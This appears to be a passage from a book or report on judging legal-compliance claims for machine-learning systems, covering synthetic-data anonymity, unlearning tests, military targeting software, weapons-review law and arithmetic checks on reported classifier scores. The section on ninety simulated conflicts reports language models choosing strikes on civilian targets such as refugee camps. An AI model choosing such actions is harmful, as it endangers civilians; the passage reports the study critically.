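An attack is better evidence than a distance metric because it attempts what the law is meant to prevent. In *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) match types of attack to the risks that EU regulators list, using membership inference, for instance, to stand for the risk of linking records. They add that the matches are incomplete and that no success rate marks the legal limit, so an attack's score is still a proxy. An attack may fail only because the attacker was weak, or succeed by using information that no real attacker would have.

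Whether data are legally personal also depends on who holds them, as the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. According to the CJEU's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), such coded data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying people. But the agency still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the agency could identify them when it collected the comments.

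The scope of the judgment is disputed. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the European Commission put its own reading into a proposal to amend the GDPR, and that the Council, which represents the member states, rejected it in February 2026. On any reading, though, a distance cannot capture the difference between recipients, because it is the same whether a hospital sends its synthetic data to one research institute or publishes them.

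Ganev and De Cristofaro recommend differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output. The limit is a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. This factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 22,000 when ε = 10. The guarantee covers everyone in the data, including outliers, so it comes closer to the legal standard than an average does. But the law does not set ε, and they call the choice an open problem. A lawyer can learn very little from a paper that reports "differentially private" without the value of ε.

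### Tests of machine unlearning

A person who asks a company to erase their data may also want the data's influence removed from a model trained on it. Retraining the model without the data is certain to do this, but it can be expensive. Machine unlearning usually means a cheaper method that adjusts the existing model to approximate the result of retraining. Scholars disagree about whether the GDPR requires either. Hanson and colleagues describe the view that a model can itself be personal data if attackers can extract information about people from it, and they cite other scholars who reject that view.

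Researchers commonly test unlearning with membership inference. If an attacker does no better than chance at telling the erased records from records the model never saw, the test counts as passed. In the simplest version, the score is

attack accuracy = correct guesses / all guesses

with 50% as the ideal when half of the records are erased ones.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) argues that weak attacks had given a false sense of privacy about inexact unlearning methods. A simple attack applies the same rule to every record, for example that a record was in the training data if the model's confidence on it is above 80%. Suppose a model's confidence on an ordinary record is 95% whether or not the record was in its training data. On an unusual record, its confidence is 20% if it never trained on the record and 60% after an attempt to unlearn it. The simple attack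 would conclude that the model never trained on the unusual record. An attacker who compared the 60% with the confidence of other models that never trained on the record would see that a trace remains.

Stronger attacks adapted to unlearning reduced or removed the protection that earlier work had claimed. The 2024 paper also found that many unlearning methods make it easier to extract information about people who stay in the training data. A company that honours one person's erasure request could therefore weaken the privacy of people who never made one, and a test on the erased records alone would not reveal this.

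An average can also hide failures that affect only some people. Suppose 100 people ask for erasure, and the attacker is right 50% of the time about 90 of them, which is no better than guessing, but 95% of the time about the other ten. The average is 54.5%, which looks close to chance, yet each of those ten people has an individual right to erasure.

More recent work has not settled how to measure success. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that papers still often report strong protection, but that existing methods are more vulnerable to attacks tailored to each record. It also separates whether the method removed the record's influence from whether an attacker can still learn something about the person, a distinction that a single score can blur.

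### The case for proxies

Developers still need metrics, and Hanson and colleagues give the best defence of them. Legal duties are abstract, a model's behaviour comes from data rather than rules a lawyer could read, and the organisation has to choose a design before any court has ruled, so it needs something it can calculate. A duty can also have several lawful readings, so lawyers may reasonably defend different measures for it. Hanson and colleagues propose that lawyers and engineers choose the measures together, train a model for each combination of readings, and record why they prefer one.

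They illustrate this with an imaginary bank that wants to detect money laundering. To avoid sex discrimination, its team can either just delete the gender column or also adjust borderline decisions to make the results for men and women more similar. For data protection, it can either just limit the number of records or also make personal details so general that each customer shares them with at least six others (k-anonymity). Combining these options with two types of model gives eight versions, and the team chooses the one called Set 3.

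| | Set 1 | Set 3 (chosen) | Set 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering cases found (recall) | 94% | 93% | 89% |
| Precision | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Conditional disparity by gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Share of data used | 84% | 70% | 72% |
| Shared personal details (k-anonymity) | No | Yes | Yes |

Hanson and colleagues made up these scores to show the method, so the table is not evidence about real banks. The scores for Set 1, including its accuracy of 85%, imply that about half of all transactions are money laundering. If the true share were one in 1,000, the same model's precision would be about 0.4%. Hanson and colleagues also call the chosen model, Set 3, a random forest, although they list it as a logistic regression. The error matters because the two types of model differ in explainability, which is one of the bank's legal requirements.

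Set 7 is the same design as Set 3 with the borderline decisions adjusted. It cuts the gender disparity from 0.11 to 0.03 but misses four more laundering cases in every 100. A legal justification for Set 3 has to explain why the bank should reject Set 7, because a customer's lawyer would ask that first. Hanson and colleagues do not explain this. They justify Set 3 by comparing its recall with that of Sets 1, 2 and 5, and say that some disparity is to be expected.

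The adjustment changes some decisions because of the customer's gender, and the bank's lawyers say that no alert should depend merely on gender. On that reading, the version with the best fairness score could be the unlawful one. A court might instead accept the adjustment as a proportionate way to reduce the disparity. The numbers are the same under both readings, so the bank has to argue for one of them.

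### From a score to a legal claim

An author who relies on a metric needs to identify the legal duty and say which part of it the metric covers. The four-fifths ratio can describe a disparity in selection, but not whether the employer needed the practice or could have used a less harmful one. An author who reports only the ratio can claim that the tool selected the two groups at similar rates, but would have to address those other questions to claim that it has no disparate impact in the legal sense.

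The author also needs evidence that the metric gets worse when the violation occurs. A team that uses distance to show anonymity could add a patient with a unique nationality to the training data, generate new records, and check whether the test fails when those records include that nationality. Yao and colleagues' example suggests that the test would still pass. A team that uses an attack to test unlearning could run the same attack on the model before erasing anything. If the attack does no better than chance then, a chance-level result after unlearning is not evidence of erasure.

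The threshold also needs a reason tied to the people the law protects, and "the usual 5th percentile" is only a convention. A hospital could instead state that it will give the data to only one institute, describe what that institute could realistically find out, and report how often a tailored attack succeeded against the most exposed patients. If it can't make that case for those patients, it can still publish the distances, but without calling the data anonymous.

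## Case reports from military targeting software

Researchers found weaknesses in synthetic data and unlearning methods that they could run themselves. Outsiders can seldom run military targeting software, so they have to judge it mostly from what developers, armed forces and lawyers publish. For each document, they can ask what it claims, what anyone measured, on which data and at what base rate, and what result would have shown the claim to be false.

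### Minimally-just AI

Scholz and Galliott's *AI in Weapons* (2018) proposes software that cancels attacks, whereas most debate about AI in weapons concerns software that selects targets. A person still chooses the target, but the weapon examines the target area and aborts the strike if it detects an unexpected protected person or object, such as someone surrendering or a building with a red cross on its roof. Scholz and Galliott call this minimally-just AI because its rules cover only what a weapon must not hit. They contrast it with Arkin's earlier design for military robots, which must also solve the much harder problem of working out which attacks are permissible.

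Scholz and Galliott write that such a system "will never take active lethal or non-lethal action" to harm protected people or infrastructure. This is true by design, since the software can only stop a strike that a person has already ordered. But if it fails to detect a red cross, the strike goes ahead. Its ability to prevent attacks on hospitals therefore depends on how reliably it detects such symbols, and Scholz and Galliott report no test of their own.

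The only measurements Scholz and Galliott discuss come from other researchers' experiments on road signs. One team altered stop signs to look worn, and a classifier read every one as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Another team used a detector, which first has to find the sign in the scene, and it recognised the altered signs every time. Scholz and Galliott take this to suggest that such tricks are harder to carry out in the field, though they accept that more research is needed. Neither team measured how often a weapon's camera would find a red cross on a damaged or dusty roof.

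Base rates matter here too. Suppose that one strike in 100 would hit something protected, and that the software has the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the court's classifier. In 1,000 strikes, it would stop nine of the ten mistaken strikes and about 50 lawful ones. Many people would accept that, but a commander who kept losing lawful strikes might switch the software off. To support a claim that the software saves lives in practice, a paper must report both error rates and give evidence that troops leave it on.

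Enemies could also exploit the software by painting a red cross on an ammunition store, which the law forbids as perfidy. Scholz and Galliott reply that targeting staff could check suspicious markings with the Red Cross, and that the weapon would react only to protected objects the staff did not expect. This solves only part of the problem, because a false symbol that appears after the order is unexpected and would still stop a lawful attack. If staff wrongly dismiss a real hospital's symbol as false, the symbol counts as expected and the strike proceeds, although the software should catch this kind of human mistake.

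The paper makes a reasonable case for building and testing such software, and Scholz and Galliott call for tests that could contribute to international standards for weapons reviews. The paper offers no evidence that any weapon already works this way.

### Athena AI

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, a product that drew on similar ideas. It is a classifier from an Australian company of the same name, developed in a government-funded project. The classifier looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts an operator that a person or object must not be attacked. The operator still makes the decision. Scholz is one of the paper's six authors, and Bornstein works for the company. Roberson and colleagues say that the tool "enhances compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law).

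Most of the paper describes how the team worked. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios of difficult targeting decisions, and academics, defence scientists and industry reviewed them. Workshops with philosophers, lawyers and human-factors experts produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. Engineers and military staff used a questionnaire about data ethics to identify risks, such as what happens if the system mislabels something. The team entered the risks in a matrix that lists a responsible person and a deadline for each action.

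The project also made "improved ethical decision making" a core technical performance indicator, but Roberson and colleagues do not say how it was measured or what the result was. They say the records for each neural network include its performance on "unseen validation footage" and any requirements it had to pass, so some outcome evidence seems to have existed, but the paper contains no error rate, sample size or pass mark. They leave a "robust review" of the design to later testing, which was to include defence scientists' independent evaluation of how people perform with the tool.

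A reader who obtained the results on that footage would still need to know how the team had split it into training and validation data. If frames from one recording were in both sets, the score could be inflated in the same way as in the schizophrenia studies. The reader would also need to know who appeared in the footage, because volunteers acting out a surrender may do so more clearly than frightened soldiers.

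Even a sound score would not show that the tool enhances compliance, because the effect depends on how operators use it. Suppose that operators working alone notice 95 of every 100 protected people, and that the classifier finds 90. If the operators stop looking and rely on the alerts, the number missed doubles from five in 100 to ten. If they keep looking just as carefully, and their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, together they miss only one person in 200.

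To test the claim, researchers could give operators the same scenarios with and without Athena AI and count how many attacks on protected people they approve. The claim would fail if Athena AI did not reduce that number. Roberson and colleagues name no result that would have counted against the claim. Their paper supports the narrower claim that the team involved lawyers and ethicists early and tracked the risks they raised.

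### Ninety simulated conflicts

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured behaviour directly, but in a different kind of system. Armed forces are exploring language models as planning aids, so Drinkall tested three general-purpose models in simulated wars. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional nations in a war that began when one attacked its neighbour. On each of 14 turns, every nation could send messages and choose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets (such as a hospital or refugee camp) and "dual-use" targets (such as a bridge or power station).

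Each model went through 30 simulations, ten in each of three regional settings. All three models are now old.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 14.77 |

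Drinkall's "civilian target rate" is the number of civilian strikes per simulation, not a share of all strikes. The six nations could take up to 252 actions in a simulation. Choosing all 252 at random would produce about 43 civilian strikes, so the models mostly avoided these targets. The models differed mainly in how often their simulations included any civilian strikes. Simulations that did averaged roughly five, whichever model was playing.

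Nations struck civilian targets more often as the wars went on, in 2.5% of the first four turns and 25.3% of the last five. A test that asked each model for a single decision at the start of a crisis would have missed most of these strikes.

Drinkall also estimated the harm from each strike, using deaths in three of the deadliest comparable events in a conflict database. These estimates need checking before anyone reuses them. The refugee camp has a value of 86 in the main table but 64 in the appendix, and the main table lists an airport where the appendix lists a school. The counts of civilian strikes do not depend on these values.

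Drinkall measured whether the models would choose a target that they had been told was civilian. The menu described the strike on the refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm", so the simulations did not test whether a model can tell a civilian from a soldier. A test of Athena AI would measure whether it recognises a civilian target. A targeting system that combined the two kinds of software could fail to recognise a civilian target, or could recognise one and choose it anyway.

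### What a simulated choice says about the law

Drinkall's abstract says that all three models "violated" the principle of distinction. The body is more careful and explains that humanitarian law binds only people, and that a language model can neither obey nor break it. The results show how often a model chose actions that would probably be unlawful if a commander carried them out.

Nobody can tell how many of the 17 or so dual-use strikes in a typical Llama simulation would have been lawful. Drinkall notes that the law has no dual-use category. A bridge is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Otherwise it is a civilian object. An attack on a lawful target must also not cause excessive civilian harm. The only information in the menu is that destroying the bridge delays troops and disrupts travel, which is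 too little to decide whether a strike would meet either test.

A single civilian strike refutes the claim that a model never selects civilian targets, and all three models made at least one. Even if a model had made none in 30 simulations, the 3/*n* rule would still allow for civilian strikes in up to about 10% of simulations like these.

Real planning software might do better or worse. The instructions that Drinkall reproduces tell each model to consider its nation's objectives and treat its decisions as having real consequences, but do not mention the law of war. An army could add legal rules and have an officer check each proposal. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no baseline for acceptable behaviour. Because no officers played the same scenario, the results cannot show whether the models were more dangerous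 than the people they might advise.

### The dispute over distinction

Suppose thorough tests show that an armed drone mistakes one civilian in 50 for a combatant. Lawyers disagree about whether using it would be illegal.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics of autonomous weapons misread the law, because distinction governs attacks and the people who launch them, not weapons. A bomb cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, yet a commander may lawfully drop one on a military target if the expected civilian harm is not excessive and the commander has taken feasible precautions to reduce it.

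Wood imagines an enemy command centre important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone would kill the soldiers, but also three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Since attackers must minimise civilian harm, Wood concludes that the attacking commander would have to use the drone.

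The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter view. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) says that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In a similar case, Wood says that using an anti-tank weapon that might hit construction vehicles could be lawful if the tanks mattered enough and no more discriminate weapon was available.

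Wood and the ICRC disagree about how to classify a foreseeable mistake. Wood treats the civilians the drone shoots as incidental casualties of an attack on the command centre, so the commander weighs their deaths against the military advantage. In the ICRC's view, each time the weapon selects and strikes someone is a separate attack, and attacking a civilian is forbidden whatever the military advantage. Neither text settles the question, because the ICRC does not make the law and Wood describes a core part of the argument as controversial.

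Both views, however, require evidence about how often a weapon errs. Wood's comparison works only because the example specifies how many civilians the drone will kill. A commander who had no idea whether the drone would shoot three civilians or also attack the office building next door would have no basis for preferring it to the bomb. Wood accepts that users must know what a weapon does reliably and what it does badly. The ICRC likens using a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict to firing blind.

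Wood and the ICRC also differ over surrender, which affects how anyone could measure those errors. Wood says that soldiers must express surrender clearly, and that machines can reliably recognise gestures such as raised hands. The ICRC replies that there is no single agreed sign. For example, France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. A sensor can also mistake a soldier putting down a rifle for one about to raise it.

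The ICRC proposes a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. The proposal does not cover Athena AI, because the ICRC's paper excludes decision-support tools. But anyone who trains a classifier to detect "signs of surrender" has to decide how to label a white flag. If the labels follow one country's interpretation, the classifier could score 100% on its test set and still give the wrong answer under another country's interpretation.

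### Proof before deployment

Software that only advises people can also affect who is attacked. In *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 article on AI in targeting, Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credited such systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in its war with Iran. They argue that states should have to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, instead of leaving others to look for evidence of harm afterwards.

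They want that proof to cover the whole system, including the model, data, screens, operators and chain of command, at the speed of a real operation. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do badly when people have only seconds to check its output. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target. If 1% of 1,000 daily targets were wrong, reviewers would have to find ten mistakes among 990 correct entries each day. Testing the model alone cannot show how many they would catch.

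Shoker and Dorsey cite the US Defense Department's claim that new software, including an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% during an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and even if it is right, it measures only speed. Planners could use the time saved to make further checks and protect more people, or to approve more strikes.

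Shoker and Dorsey report that Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in almost the same period. The deaths make claims of precision hard to accept without further evidence, but they don't measure the software's error rate. Lawful strikes can kill civilians, and nobody knows how many would have died if people had chosen the targets without AI.

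If legality depends on the circumstances of each attack, as Wood argues, no test before deployment can prove that every future use will be lawful. Tests can show under which conditions the system makes few enough mistakes, and armed forces can then restrict its use to those conditions.

### Weapons reviews and secrecy

States could already impose such restrictions through the Article 36 review of new weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) imagines tests of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. The vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and tell commanders about these limits.

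The duty also covers "means of warfare". Buchan argues that these include software that identifies targets for human operators, such as Israel's Lavender, which marks suspected members of armed groups. By that reasoning, Athena AI would probably need a review too. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its policy might not require a review of such software.

Process evidence is appropriate for some of these legal duties. Article 36 requires a state to make a legal assessment, and dated records can show that qualified people made it. The duty to take feasible precautions is also largely a duty to make an effort. In Buchan's view, the review duty begins when a state first studies a weapon, so it makes sense to hold workshops while engineers can still change the design, as was done for Athena AI. The workshops also leave a record of who knew about a risk and what they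 did about it, which could matter after an unlawful attack.

But a reviewer who has to decide when soldiers may use a classifier also needs its error rates, including how often it mislabels civilians. A risk matrix can show that the seller considered such errors without showing how often they happen. Buchan stresses that a state buying a weapon has to conduct its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances.

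Buchan warns that good test results without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". A large number of independent test cases can make luck an unlikely explanation. A harder problem is that the software may have learned something that works only in the test conditions, such as recognising one army's uniforms in summer. Testing in other conditions or explaining what the software responds to can reveal this.

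Outsiders can rarely check whether any of this has happened. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews, and most reviews are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a system that passed a demanding test from one that passed an easy test or was never tested. Even when a state announces that a system has passed, nobody else can see which conditions the reviewer set or whether troops kept to them. If no error rate is published, someone may still have measured one.

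Some of the secrecy is justified. An enemy who learned that a classifier often mistakes a particular posture for surrender could train soldiers to adopt it. Scholz and Galliott, however, want developers of software that detects protected symbols to share code and images of red crosses in realistic settings, so that others can find weaknesses and poorer countries can use the software.

Armed forces could also publish some results without revealing how to fool a system. They could state how many protected people were in the test, how many the system missed and who ran the test. They could then let independent experts with security clearance inspect the rest. The government that funded Athena AI could have made this a condition of its funding.

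## Checks a reviewer can run on a paper and its code

Armed forces rarely publish error rates, but most applied papers about courts, hospitals or hiring do, and a reviewer can learn a lot from them with simple arithmetic. The invented abstract below contains all three recurrent failures: testing on data the model has already seen, measuring a proxy, and letting a large majority class mask errors.

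> Rule R forbids courts from publishing judgments that identify a private party. Our classifier flags such judgments before release. We collected 5,000 documents from a court's website, including corrected versions of earlier judgments, and randomly split them into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Clerks labelled a document positive if a party's name remained in it, and 50 test documents were positive. The classifier had 97.0% accuracy and 75% precision. It therefore ensures compliance with rule R.

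### An audit in seven steps

1. **Find the sentence that claims compliance.** Here it is the last one. The word "ensures" makes it a claim about results, not about the authors' efforts or about helping clerks.

2. **Name the standard.** Rule R covers any judgment from which a reader could identify a private party. The clerks only looked for names, so their labels are a proxy, and no score on them can show that the court obeys the rule.

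3. **Find the number offered in support.** The word "therefore" rests mainly on the accuracy of 97.0%. A program that never flags anything would score 95.0% on the same test set.

4. **Trace the data behind it.** A judgment and its corrected version are nearly the same text, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The authors should have kept all versions of a judgment on one side.

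5. **Rebuild the confusion matrix.** An accuracy of 97.0% on 1,000 documents means 30 errors. If the classifier found *x* of the 50 positive documents, it missed 50 − *x*, so the remaining *x* − 20 errors were false alarms. Precision is then *x* / (2*x* − 20), which equals 75% when *x* is 30. The classifier found 30 positive documents, missed 20 and raised 10 false alarms. Its sensitivity, which the abstract leaves out, is 60%.

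6. **Compare the test base rate with that of real use.** In the test set, 5% of documents are positive. Suppose the court's records put the real figure at 1%. Among 10,000 judgments, the classifier would find 60 of the 100 positive ones and raise about 104 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 75% to 37%. Its accuracy would be 98.6%, below the 99% of a program that never flags.

7. **Ask what would refute the claim.** If the classifier ensures compliance, it must not miss an identifying judgment. It missed 20 in the authors' own test, so the claim is false even before anyone looks for leakage.

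A more modest last sentence would be defensible: "The classifier found 30 of the 50 test documents in which a party's name remained (95% confidence interval 46–72%)." The paper would also have to state that some of those documents had near-copies in the training set.

### Scores that cannot all be true

Sometimes a reviewer cannot rebuild the confusion matrix because no counts fit the reported scores. Suppose the paper had reported a sensitivity of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.99 on the same 1,000 documents. A sensitivity of 0.60 means the classifier found 30 of the 50 positive documents. Even with no false positives, it would be right about only 30 + 950 = 980 documents, so its accuracy could not exceed 0.98. Either one of the scores or the description of the test set is wrong.

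A quicker check needs no counts at all. Because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, it has to lie between them. A paper that reports 95% accuracy, 90% sensitivity and 93% specificity contains a mistake, whatever its test set looked like. When the three scores are compatible, they reveal the base rate of the test set:

base rate = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity)

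The reviewer can compare the result with the data that the authors describe.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, by Attila Fazekas and György Kovács, generalizes this arithmetic. The reviewer supplies the reported scores, their precision, and the numbers of positive and negative test cases. The simplest version tries every possible pair of true positives and true negatives, which for the court's test set means 51 × 951 = 48,501 pairs. The scores are consistent if at least one pair produces all of them; otherwise, they cannot come from that test set.

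A faster version tries each number of true positives and solves for the true negatives. In one of the paper's examples, a test set has 40 positive and 70 negative cases, and the reported accuracy is 0.927. With 30 true positives, the number of true negatives would have to be between 71.86 and 72.08. The only whole number in that range is 72, but there are 70 negative cases, so the program rejects 30 true positives. Solving for the true negatives makes the method fast enough for test sets with millions of cases.

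A rounded score stands for a range of values. A reported 0.945 could be anything from 0.9445 to 0.9455, or from 0.944 to 0.946 if the authors might have rounded up or down instead of to the nearest digit. The example above fails under ordinary rounding, because 0.99 then means at least 0.985, which 980 correct answers cannot reach. It passes under the wider range, which runs from 0.98 to 1.00 and just includes 0.98. If the paper had reported 0.990, the scores would fail either way. Extra decimal places therefore make a paper easier to check, even though they add little information about how good a model is.

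A contradiction is certain if the reviewer has described the experiment correctly, because the method does not rely on probability. It does not show which number is wrong, and the mistake may be only a misprint. The paper that presents the method seems to contain one. For 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases, it gives an accuracy of 0.6801 and lists 743 true positives and 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives as consistent with that figure. Those counts give an accuracy of about 0.682, so the printed figure should probably be 0.6821.

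Passing the test proves little. The scores in the invented abstract are perfectly consistent, although the data leak and the labels miss the target.

### Cross-validation

Many papers use k-fold cross-validation instead of a single test set. Researchers divide the data into *k* parts, or folds, and test on each fold in turn after training on the others. They then combine the results by adding up the counts or averaging the scores. Suppose a model finds nine of ten positive cases in one fold and neither of the two in another. Adding the counts gives a sensitivity of 9/12, or 75%, while averaging 90% and 0% gives 45%.

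If the authors added the counts across folds, the reviewer can treat the totals as one test set. Averaged scores are harder to check, because five folds of ten positive and ten negative cases each already allow about ten billion combinations of counts. Fazekas and Kovács therefore use integer linear programming, a standard technique for checking whether any whole numbers satisfy a set of linear conditions. It works for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy, but not for precision or F1, whose formulas are not linear in the counts.

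Authors often do not report how many positive cases each fold contained. In that case, the method tests every possible division of the cases into folds. There are 673 divisions for 30 positive cases, 300 negative cases and five folds. The method finds an inconsistency only if every division fails. If the paper does not explain how the authors combined the folds, the reviewer can test both ways of combining them.

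*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) is a free Python package that runs these tests. It has 17 test functions for different kinds of experiment and ready-made settings for ten public medical datasets. For those datasets, the reviewer only has to enter the scores. The first version did not support repeated random splits, which are common in medicine.

### What the checks found in medical papers

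**Blood vessels in the eye.** Programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina label every pixel as vessel or background. The photograph is a disc inside a black rectangle, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside the disc, which any program can label correctly. Suppose vessels make up 10% of all pixels, and a program correctly labels 70% of the vessel pixels and 97% of the background inside the disc. Its accuracy is 93.1% inside the disc and 95.2% on the whole rectangle.

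Fazekas and Kovács tested the scores in 100 papers under both assumptions about which pixels were counted. About 30% of the scores fitted neither assumption. Each of the rest fitted only one, which showed what the authors had counted. The papers had ranked programs by scores that were not comparable, even though all the papers used the same test images.

A 2017 paper on preterm birth by Acharya and colleagues is one of the 11 that Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt because they suspected oversampling before the split. It reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. The base-rate formula, which is only approximate for averaged folds, gives a share of positive cases of 48%, but only 38 of the 300 pregnancies in the database (13%) ended early. The paper mentions using artificial cases to raise the number of positives to 244,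 which is 48% of the resulting 506 cases.

The full test confirms this, since none of the 918 possible divisions of the original data fits the scores, but the enlarged dataset can produce them. The scores therefore cannot come from ordinary five-fold cross-validation on the 300 real cases, though this does not prove that Acharya and colleagues tested on artificial ones. Reaching that conclusion required three published numbers, whereas Vandewiele and colleagues had to rebuild the models.

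**Skin lesions.** Fazekas and Kovács also took the ten most cited papers from a survey of skin-lesion classifiers and could test seven. Two passed. Three contained one to three sets of scores that did not fit, possibly because of misprints. All 20 sets in a 2018 paper by Harangi failed, and Fazekas and Kovács found no alternative reading that explained them.

In a 2020 paper by Al-masni and colleagues, four of eight sets failed because the scores were averages over both classes, weighted by class size. For sensitivity, this gives

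(p / N) × (TP / p) + (n / N) × (TN / n) = (TP + TN) / N

where *p* and *n* are the numbers of positive and negative cases and *N* is their sum. The result is simply accuracy under another name. On that definition, the classifier in the invented abstract would have a "sensitivity" of 97%, although it missed 20 of 50 positive documents. A reviewer who sees the word "weighted" beside a sensitivity should ask for the separate figure for the rare class.

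### What checklists make authors report

A reviewer cannot tell from arithmetic where the data came from or what the labels mean, but several checklists require authors to explain both. Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet has 21 questions about leakage, in which authors have to argue that the test data never interacted with the training data, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases come from the population their claim is about. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, most papers make none of these arguments in full.

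*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist of 32 items for research in any field that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Two other tools are for medical prediction models. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging a study's quality, 16 about how researchers built the model and 18 about how they tested it.

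| Tool | Data splits | Target | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model info sheet | Why training and test data are separate | Not covered | Not covered |
| REFORMS | "Methods to address dependencies or duplicates between the training and test datasets" | Definition of the outcome variable | Number of cases in each class; why the metric suits the task |
| TRIPOD+AI | How the authors divided the data, and how training and test data differ | "Clearly define the outcome that is being predicted and the time horizon" | "If class imbalance methods were used, state why and how this was done" |
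| PROBAST+AI | Validation strategy and risk of leakage | How and when researchers measured the outcome | Misused corrections for imbalance, a gap in the 2019 version |

The REFORMS item on duplicates would require the paper in the invented abstract to explain how it handled corrected versions. REFORMS also deals most directly with proxies. It tells authors to describe how they measured the outcome and to note any way it may not match the concept it stands for. An honest answer here would be that the clerks looked for names, while rule R is about identification.

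The TRIPOD+AI item on class imbalance covers only corrections such as oversampling, and whether the model was adjusted afterwards. A model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients will usually overestimate the risk of a rare disease unless someone corrects its probabilities. The item doesn't apply to papers that made no correction for imbalance, even if their accuracy comes almost entirely from the majority class. Other items are more useful for an audit because they call for the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis. With those counts and the reported sensitivity and specificity, a reviewer can rebuild the confusion matrix.

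Collins and colleagues warn that TRIPOD+AI is "not a quality appraisal tool", since authors can report a badly designed study completely. PROBAST+AI is meant for judging the design. Assessors rate participants and data, inputs, outcome, and analysis separately. They consider whether each input would be available at the time of use, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied PROBAST+AI. This check would expose the use of final billing codes. According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, another review that used the tool, a single high-risk rating makes the overall rating high, which is sensible because a large sample does not make up for leaked data.

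Neither REFORMS nor TRIPOD+AI has an item on legal compliance, so the reviewer still has to find the paper's legal claim, identify the legal duty it refers to, and ask what evidence would refute the claim.

### Why the paper alone is not enough

Reading the four civil-war papers would not have revealed their errors. Kapoor and Narayanan tried their info sheets on those papers and concluded that the sheets would have exposed every error. But they already knew the errors, so their test shows only that the questions cover them. It doesn't show that the original authors would have answered correctly. For example, a researcher who doesn't know that a program used the outcomes to fill gaps in the test data will write that the test data are clean.

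Kapoor and Narayanan accept that wrong answers on a sheet could reassure reviewers, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. They argue that a precise answer is at least easier to challenge than no answer. This seems right, but only if someone can check the answer against the code and data.

Authors often don't share data they have promised to share later. REFORMS cites a study by Gabelica and colleagues of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data on request, and for 93% of the papers they did not. Even shared code may not run. Liu and Salganik, who edited a special issue on predicting children's lives, spent 13 months trying to reproduce its 12 papers and succeeded with seven. A reviewer should therefore ask for the code and data before recommending publication.

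If the data are confidential, authors can release a synthetic version, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for their study of the health-cost algorithm. A reviewer can run the code on it to see the order of the steps, but it will not show whether the same patient is in both the real training set and the real test set. To check that, the reviewer can write a short test and ask the authors to run it on the real data and send back the output.

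### Quick tests on code

| Test | What the reviewer does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Compares training and test sets by case number, person and near-identical text | The same case or person is in both |
| Order of steps | Finds the line that splits the data, and moves any earlier step that learns from the data to after it | The score falls |
| Shuffled labels | Assigns the labels at random and reruns everything, including the preparation of the data | The AUC stays well above 0.5 |
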